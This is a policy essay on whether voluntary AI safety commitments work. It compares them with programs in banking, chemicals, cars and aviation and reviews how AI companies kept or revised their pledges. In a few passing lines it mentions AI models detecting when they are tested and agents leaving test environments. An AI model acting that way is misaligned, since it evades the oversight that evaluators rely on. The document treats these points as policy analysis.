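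*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) models a game in which developers race to dominate a field of AI. Working safely is slower and more expensive, while cutting corners is faster but may cause a disaster in which the developer loses its winnings. Punishing everyone who takes risks can stifle useful innovation in this game, because some risks are worth taking. Results were better when developers could choose whether to sign a safety pledge and only those who signed and then broke it were penalised, either by other developers or by an institution.

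This result supports voluntary commitments under conditions that current AI promises mostly don't meet. It requires someone to detect and punish cheating, but the White House accord carries no legal penalty. The result also applies to short races. In the game, a disaster takes away only the developer's own winnings, which is much milder than harming people who never entered the race, so real developers have less reason to be careful than those in the game.

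### Whether promises weaken support for a law

In all these models, companies make promises partly to make a law less likely. The best-known experiments found that this works on real people. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested voters, environmental activists and government officials on six topics: bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may harm bees, plastic packaging and wind turbines.

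People first read arguments for and against a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food containers, and said whether the government should adopt it. They then answered again after reading that companies had acted voluntarily. The researchers varied whether all or half of the companies took part and how much they did. In the plastics version, the companies used either 70% or 30% recycled material. In the tuna version, they stopped fishing in either 40% or 20% of the waters where tuna live.

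*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) describes a survey of two groups of activists. The first was 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, who completed the survey in late 2013. The second was 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change, 16% of the signatories whom the researchers emailed.

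Voluntary action made all three groups less likely to want the strict rule, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) describes simulations based on the results. The side that favored regulation won 68% of the simulations without voluntary action, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when it made an ambitious one. Because these figures count wins, a fairly modest change in opinion could shift them a lot. But they suggest that an industry can get most of the political benefit of an ambitious promise from a weak one, as long as every company joins.

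Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to the general public. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the US population, using real company material instead of the earlier study's invented scenarios. Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for a bottle deposit law, and they didn't make the company more persuasive when it argued for or against the law.

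For the second experiment, the researchers chose the insecticide issue, where the earlier study had found its largest effect. Reading about Walmart's voluntary efforts raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People thought the problem was already being solved, which lowered support, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to fight a law, which raised it. Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier study's test of a promise by the whole industry. They found no effect in the full sample, and a drop in support of less than 2 points among people who passed a check that they had taken in the material.

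*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) also found that announced changes in company practice, such as selling cage-free eggs, can increase support for a law that requires them, though the effects differ by people's politics. So company promises probably do not reduce voters' support for law by much. The finding about officials would be more secure if it had been replicated, but Kim and colleagues did not test officials, and they note that little can be concluded from their results about companies that lobby regulators directly. Officials are also the people AI companies mostly deal with.

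Public support for AI rules has hardly softened since the first pledges of 2023. According to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for stricter rules, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, including almost 80% of Republicans. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the pledges, but public opinion is plainly not the obstacle to a federal law.

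### What the threat is worth in December 2026

President Trump is the obstacle to AI legislation. In September, after the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown, he asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, thinks Congress should not rush AI legislation.

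Republicans lose control of the House in January. By Wiblin's account, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so a bill backed by every Democrat would also need four Republican votes. This looks achievable, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have been pressing for action. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin would like to see an override but thinks it would be hard to achieve at the current level of concern.

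As a rough guess, a strong bill, with mandatory testing and the power to stop a dangerous model, has an even chance of passing both chambers before this Congress ends in January 2029. A bill that gets that far has perhaps one chance in five of becoming law, whether by a veto override, a trade inside a larger bill or a change of mind by Trump. Together, these guesses put the chance of a strong law at about 10%. In the example, a company facing a 10% chance of a law at level 10 would promise at most about 3.2.

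Other people would guess differently, but the largest promise the company would accept depends on the square root of the threat, so it changes proportionally less than the guess does. At 5% the company would promise up to 2.2, and at 20% up to 4.5. Halving the threat reduces the largest acceptable promise by less than a third.

Weaker laws are much more likely, with perhaps an even chance of passing. Wiblin expects that some measures could get 70 or more Senate votes, and mentions requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft. He is less sure about mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protections and "kill switches". A House bill from July 2026 would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down their systems. Congress could also add money for CAISI to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

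Committees can hold hearings without the president's signature and make company staff answer under oath about training runs, internal incidents and unpublished test results. This would raise the chance that someone catches a broken promise, though it would not by itself make a law much more likely. In the example, raising the chance of detection has the same effect as a proportional rise in the chance of the law.

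A disaster could quickly change the estimated chance of a strong law. Wiblin guesses that overcoming the president's opposition would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hacks. If such an event raised the chance of a strong law to 50%, the company in the example would promise up to 7.1. Officials who expect another incident therefore have a reason to prepare terms in advance, since companies may be willing to accept them for only a few weeks.

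State legislatures and the Commerce Department can both threaten developers without Congress. States can pass laws without Trump's agreement, and three already have, although companies hope that a federal law will override them. In June 2026, Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models by sending a letter. Developers have to consider that letter when deciding whether to give CAISI early access, so promises about access have a credible threat behind them as long as the administration wants access. The threat behind promises to slow down development is much weaker, because only the president could enforce them quickly and Trump opposes the idea.

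## What voluntary programs achieved in other industries

Other industries have made voluntary promises for decades, and a few have records good enough to test whether the promises worked. The best records come from American chemical plants, which since 1987 have had to report their toxic emissions to a public database, the Toxic Release Inventory, whether or not they join a voluntary program. Economists can therefore compare companies that made a promise with similar companies that did not. The evidence on programs for banks, cars and pilots is weaker because they have no such comparison group.

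### Investment banks under optional supervision

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, offered to let the brokerage arms of the big investment banks use mathematical models, instead of the standard rule, to calculate how much capital they had to hold. In return, a bank's parent company had to consent to supervision of the whole group. The banks had a second reason to accept, because European law would have restricted their business there unless they could show that an American regulator supervised the whole group.

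Seven firms joined the SEC's voluntary supervision program. The SEC directly supervised five of them: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They agreed to let the SEC examine their books, keep their capital ratios above a fixed minimum and hold enough cash to operate for a year without unsecured loans. The SEC had about 13 people to monitor the firms and seven to inspect them.

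Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that the bank had met the program's capital and liquidity requirements. The rules assumed that a bank in a crisis would lose only its unsecured loans, but Bear Stearns' lenders refused to make secured loans too. SEC staff knew that the bank held more mortgage securities than its own limits allowed, borrowed heavily and had too few people managing its risks, but they did not make it fix these problems. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms to the program before it finished inspecting them.

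SEC chairman Christopher Cox announced the end of the program in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), saying the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the program's mandate, and that most of the audit's findings resulted from the SEC's lack of legal authority over the parent companies. By then Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving under Federal Reserve supervision.

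Cox's verdict is only partly convincing. Bear Stearns never opted out, and it would also have met the same ratios under a compulsory program. Federal Reserve supervision of Citigroup was mandatory, yet the bank still needed a government rescue that November. Cox also had an interest in blaming the law rather than his own staff. But supervisors who know a bank can leave have a reason not to press it, which may help explain why the SEC's staff did so little about the risks they had noticed. The audit was not meant to determine what caused the collapse.

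### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputation of the whole American chemical industry suffered, and by 1990 only 14% of the public viewed it favorably. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

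The codes specified activities for companies to carry out but not results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions without specifying their size. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the program with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with what would be expected from a plant of that size and type. Large, well-known and relatively dirty companies were more likely to join. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. That difference lost statistical significance when King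 and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were more confident that the program did not help than that it did harm.

Members are hard to compare with non-members because companies that choose to join may differ in ways the data do not capture. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this by using factors that affect whether a company joins but should not affect pollution at a particular plant, such as conditions at the company's other plants. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect depends on the method, however, and an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*,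 found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7–9% in a few.

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. A likely explanation is that companies already have a strong interest in preventing explosions, which destroy their own plants and stop production, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A program that spreads good practice can help companies act on that interest.

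Responsible Care also benefited the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical firms after the program began. Companies could therefore get much of what they wanted from the program without reducing their emissions faster.

From 2005 the association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, and it gave them until the end of 2007 to complete the audits. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The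 auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not how much it emitted.

By the time of the audits, government rules covered most of the original program's activities. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the 2019 study, reports that the share rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that the association's members have cut their sulfur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39% since 2017. That figure compares members with their own past, so it cannot show how much the program contributed.

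### The 33/50 program for toxic releases

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies and asked them to release less of 17 toxic chemicals. It aimed to cut national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. Companies chose their own targets. The EPA gave participants certificates and publicity, and did not penalize companies that refused or dropped out.

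The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. According to EPA (1999), 1,294 companies took part, about 13% of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of 1988 releases. By 1995 participants had cut their releases by 64% and non-participants by 40%.

The dispute is about how much of this the program caused. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 review by Congress's auditors, found that 40% of the cuts to date came before the program existed and 26% came from companies outside it. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, also required the United States to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. The other 15 still fell by half between 1988 and 1995, so the treaty does not explain the whole decline.

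As a rough check, the table converts the EPA's totals into average yearly reductions for the two years before the program and the five years that the EPA counts as the program's lifetime.

| | 1988–1990, before the program | 1990–1995, during the program |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year |
| Non-participants | 3.6% a year | 8.5% a year |
| Participants' lead | 7.2 points | 6.1 points |

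Participants were already cutting their releases much faster than other companies before the EPA wrote to anyone, and their lead did not grow afterwards. This suggests that the program mostly attracted companies already reducing their emissions. The comparison would miss any influence the program had on companies that declined to join, and it would understate the program's effect if participants had used up their cheapest reductions by 1990.

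More careful studies disagree. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, report that an early study credited the program with significant reductions, but a later one found that the effect vanished after allowing for changes over time. In the later study, *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) attribute the decline to an independent trend. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, then compared 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Plants that had also signed up individually did no better than the others. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that another study of individual plants did find a reduction, although it also included plants whose parent companies had never joined.

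However much credit the program deserves, the EPA could tell which companies had kept their pledges. Of the 779 companies whose pledges it could measure against a 1988 baseline, 593 met or beat their targets. The other 186 released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990.

### Automatic emergency braking

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with about 99% of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. The system applies the brakes by itself when a crash is imminent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) negotiated the promise with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. NHTSA said the promise would put the technology in cars three years sooner than a regulation could.

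By the end of 2023 all 20 companies had kept the promise. This was easy because the technology already existed and was getting cheaper, buyers liked it, and the institute had been rating cars on it for years. The two organizations published each carmaker's progress every year, and "nearly all" meant 95% of vehicles. The brakes also seem to work. In the institute's studies, cars with them had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as similar cars without them.

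But the promise was modest. A system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 miles an hour in a single test at 12 or 25 miles an hour, and it did not have to detect pedestrians. Consumer groups had petitioned for a binding rule two months before the announcement, and NHTSA rejected their petition in 2017. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to write a binding rule. The rule, issued in April 2024, required carmakers to build cars that avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and that detect pedestrians in the dark, by September 2029. In January 2025 the carmakers' trade association sued to overturn it.

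No group of carmakers stayed outside the promise to serve as a comparison, so nobody can say exactly how much it sped up the adoption of a braking technology that was already spreading. It probably brought a basic version to cheaper models sooner. It may also have delayed the stronger standard, as the theory of voluntary action and law would predict.

### Carbon dioxide from European cars

European carmakers made a more expensive promise in 1998. Their association told the European Commission, the EU's executive, that new cars its members sold in 2008 would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, about 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission said it would propose a law if the industry missed these targets.

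Average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell quickly at first, as buyers switched to diesel, and then more slowly. They went from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to about 158 in 2007, when the Commission concluded that the industry would miss its target. A 2009 law set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with a separate target for each manufacturer and fines for every excess gram on every car sold. The average reached about 127 grams in 2013, two years early. It fell by about 5 grams a year between 2007 and 2013, compared with a little over 2 grams a year under the voluntary commitment.

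The promise applied to the whole industry, with no binding share for any one company, so a maker of heavy cars could leave the cuts to a maker of small ones. Cutting emissions also meant selling lighter or less powerful cars, which earned less. The threat of a law was explicit, but a carmaker that did nothing in 1999 could expect no penalty for more than ten years.

Emissions fell faster under the law than under the carmakers' promise, but the official figures overstate the difference. Carmakers learned to do well in the official laboratory test, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew from about 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. Fuel prices, national car taxes and the recession after 2008 also reduced emissions.

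### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report errors and near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. Anyone in aviation can file a report, and the system now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

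The FAA can still record a violation it discovers on its own, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

The system has produced thousands of warnings about confusing charts, runway layouts and procedures. Nobody has measured how many accidents it prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, and there is no comparison group of airlines without the system. NASA warns that people choose what to report, so the number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is.

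### Conditions for success

| Program | Measurable target | Who measured | Cost of keeping the promise | Penalty for leaving or failing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banks | Yes, but it missed the main danger | SEC | Low, since capital rules were more flexible | Loss of the flexible rules | One bank collapsed while compliant |
| Responsible Care | No | The companies, then private auditors | Each company decided | Expulsion, never used | No better on pollution, fewer accidents |
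| 33/50 | Yes | EPA, from mandatory reports | Each company decided | None | Goal met early, cause disputed |
| Automatic braking | Yes | NHTSA and the insurers' institute | Low | Bad publicity | Kept, to a low standard |
| European car emissions | Yes, for the whole industry | Governments | High | A law, years later | Missed |
| Aviation reporting | None needed | NASA | Very low | Loss of protection | Heavy use, unmeasured effect |

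No single condition explains all the results in the table, and six cases are too few to separate the effects of each condition, but broader comparisons support a similar conclusion. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, says effective programs rely on outside coercion, impartial evaluation and a way to revise the rules. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes a pooled analysis that covered nine earlier studies and linked disappointing results to weak goals.

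**A measurable target.** Carmakers could count the cars that had automatic brakes, but the safety of a frontier model has no comparable measure. Officials can record whether a company handed over a model, for how many days, and whether it published a safety framework. These are activities, like the practices in the Responsible Care codes, and a company can complete them all without becoming safer. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring results, but Bear Stearns also passed its tests before it collapsed. A test covers only the failures its designers thought of, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

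Chemical accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm, so King and Lenox judged companies by their routine emissions. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent. The closest may be minor incidents, such as agents leaving their test environment, but companies that look harder for these will find more and appear less safe.

The 33/50 program depended on a law, the Toxic Release Inventory, which required companies to report the same data whether or not they joined. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible", and AI is one of those industries today. A law that only required every large developer to report incidents and internal test results in a standard form would make voluntary promises much easier to check. It would be only a start, though, since the chemical companies' auditors were also outsiders and measured the wrong thing.

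The best example of a voluntary program backed by a credible threat comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. According to King and Lenox, one scholar judged it highly successful. He also noted that it had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

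Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no agency can routinely shut down a model at a private inspector's request. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 came closest to such a threat, but it was improvised, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act on the industry's own inspections. The European carmakers' experience shows that the threat must also be close enough to matter to the managers making the decision.

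Resources (2007), a magazine article by two economists who compared programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, reports effects between zero and 28%, with about 5% typical for energy and climate. They found it hard to recommend voluntary programs "where there is a clear desire for major changes in behavior". For AI, this suggests companies will readily allow a few weeks of government testing that fits their release schedule, but are much less likely to slow down their research or withhold a profitable model.

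Responsible Care also shows that companies do more to prevent failures that would harm them. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset, so its promises about security deserve more trust than its promises about misuse, where strangers bear most of the harm. Its incentive to protect the weights is still weaker than the public needs, because a thief could do far more damage with the model than the developer would lose.

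In the 1990s Denmark gave energy-intensive companies a rebate of nearly 100% on a carbon tax if they signed an efficiency agreement, and a company that did not follow through had to repay it all. Programs like this had much higher participation than programs with weak incentives, according to *Resources*, but the effect on each participant was only a little larger. Companies in the bank program also had something to lose by leaving, but the SEC did not use its position to demand changes. A penalty therefore helps only if whoever measures compliance is willing to report a failure. The White House accord has neither a rebate to repay nor a legal penalty.

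The chemical studies also needed time and a large number of companies, and AI oversight will never have either. King and Lenox published their results about a decade after Responsible Care began, when the emissions they measured were still a problem. A comparable study of the September 2026 accord would cover six companies and appear long after the models it described had gone out of use. Officials will therefore have to judge AI promises one company at a time, from inspections and incidents.

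Aviation reporting is probably the easiest of the six programs to copy, because it needs no definition of a safe model. Engineers at competing companies could report near misses to a neutral body, which would remove identifying details and warn the others. Anonymizing the reports would be harder than in aviation, because there are so few developers that they could often guess whose model was involved. The FAA can also reward pilots who report mistakes by waiving licence suspensions, whereas CAISI has no penalties to waive. A state with a frontier law that carries penalties, such as California, may therefore be better placed than the federal government to try such a program.

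## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

AI has no public record like the Toxic Release Inventory, so anyone checking whether AI companies have kept their commitments has to rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Scoring the 2023 pledges

The most thorough check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that signed the Biden White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

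The companies had made eight promises. They would attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made audio and images, publish reports on their models, study social risks, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Most of these were too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the wording of the pledge. The three questions about model weights were whether the company stores them securely, limits access to staff who need it, and runs a program to detect insider threats.

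The researchers then collected what each company had published by December 31, 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They disagreed on 117, about a quarter, and the whole team settled those cases. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording.

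The companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the US government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

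The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report it as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results because they score Palantir, a data-analysis firm, inconsistently. In their text, they list it among 11 companies with no points for weight security, but in their charts they give it all three available points. Without Palantir's three points, the companies earned 8 of 48 points, or 17%, and with them, 11 of 48, or 22.9%. Wang and colleagues also write that no company earned full marks, so they probably intended 17%. The overall average is about 53% either way.

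These results describe the end of 2024 and are now out of date. Since then, the number of developers with US testing agreements has risen from two to five. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement to share information about threats and flaws through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, reports that the Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what kind of incident. Google DeepMind now publishes a recommended security level for the weights of any model that crosses one of its danger thresholds.

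### How far to trust the 53%

A low score may only mean that a company did not disclose what it was doing. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights carefully but keeps its methods private scores the same as one that leaves them unguarded. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every security measure could help thieves. But they point out that at least one company had publicly answered each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm.

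The scoring was too lenient in places. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models but still received all four points for the promise to label such content. Leaving those 32 points out of both the score and the total lowers the average from 53% to 50%. The researchers also gave credit for any reasonable step. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

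The July 2023 version of the pledge covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. Under a strict reading, a company could sign it and release a weaker model without having to meet its commitments. The researchers scored each company's flagship model anyway, which fits the public's understanding of the pledge but perhaps not its wording.

The score also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the promises better. The same doubt applies to the 33/50 program for toxic chemicals. Determining whether the promises had an effect would take evidence of what each AI company was doing before it signed.

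The commitments most plausibly affected things that companies had little commercial reason to do. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed government testing agreements 13 months after they promised to share information with governments. But the pledge may not have led to these agreements, because Anthropic's chief executive was already asking senators for a testing regime in the week after the White House announcement.

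Companies' accounts of their compliance are sometimes generous. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models met its promise to share information, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited a program that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. More usefully, Anthropic keeps a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done to meet it, so readers can see which claims to check.

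### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to check. Each of the 16 signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025 (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*).

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by the nonprofit evaluator METR, shows which companies have published a safety framework. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, it included frameworks from ten of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul. Four more companies signed later. The table shows the status in December 2025.

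| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
| Four later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, MiniMax |

That makes 12 out of 20. None of the six original signatories without a framework in March 2025 had produced one by December. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none. Both release models that anyone can download and modify, so the companies that have not kept the promise include two whose safeguards are among the easiest to remove.

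DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 they and 15 other companies signed a Chinese set. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the signatories promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but it did not publish the results.

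A published framework may not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the 12 documents, found that a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would still score only 54%. The median score was about 18%. The study also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept them. Pistillo gives the example of a danger threshold in OpenAI's first framework, which depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to somebody making a weapon. Careful readers could easily disagree about whether a model had met that threshold.

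He was writing in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found few numerical thresholds. xAI has some, for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control, but its framework doesn't tie them to particular safeguards. It also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a test reveals. Most other companies set out safeguards for each threshold but leave the threshold itself to judgement.

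Companies have also taken longer to carry out their frameworks than to write them. By mid-2026, two years after the Seoul summit, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of theirs into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on it. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so this part of the promise is no longer voluntary for the biggest American companies.

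### How three companies rewrote their frameworks

At Seoul, companies also agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to stop unilaterally. The table covers the first three companies, using the versions of their pledges that the Institute reviewed.

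| | Strengthened | Weakened or removed | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Regular risk reports, a yearly outside check of procedure | The commitment to pause | It may weigh its risks against competitors' |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Self-replication, concealment of abilities, risks from internal use | The ban on releasing models above "medium" risk, tests of persuasion | It may relax safeguards on three conditions |
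| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Manipulation, misalignment, internal use | The pause commitments in earlier versions | Reviewers read it as not requiring strict application |

**Anthropic.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The first version sorted models into safety levels. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

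Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the new version as keeping what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

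Parts of the new policy support that description. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review does not cover whether the results were safe, which was also the weakness of the chemical industry's audits. The policy also separates Anthropic's own commitments from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, including that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

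According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also announced the change openly. Critics reply that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding. Anthropic has a fair case that it did not break its own rules, but the critics have a better case that outsiders cannot rely on its commitments. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage,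 and Anthropic gave up its promise because competition had made stopping a disadvantage.

The company has still held back at times when no rule required it to, though it can stop doing so whenever it likes. In April 2026 it gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and it later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI wrote its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Version 2 is now in force (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that under this version, OpenAI can release a "high risk" model once it has taken adequate steps to reduce the danger, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

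Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI also stopped testing models specifically for persuasion, a category in which its recent models had already reached "medium". Under the old rule, reaching the next level would have blocked a release. OpenAI said it would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns, and would watch for violations. That may work against campaigns that use ChatGPT openly, but it means OpenAI learns about a persuasive model's effects after people start using it.

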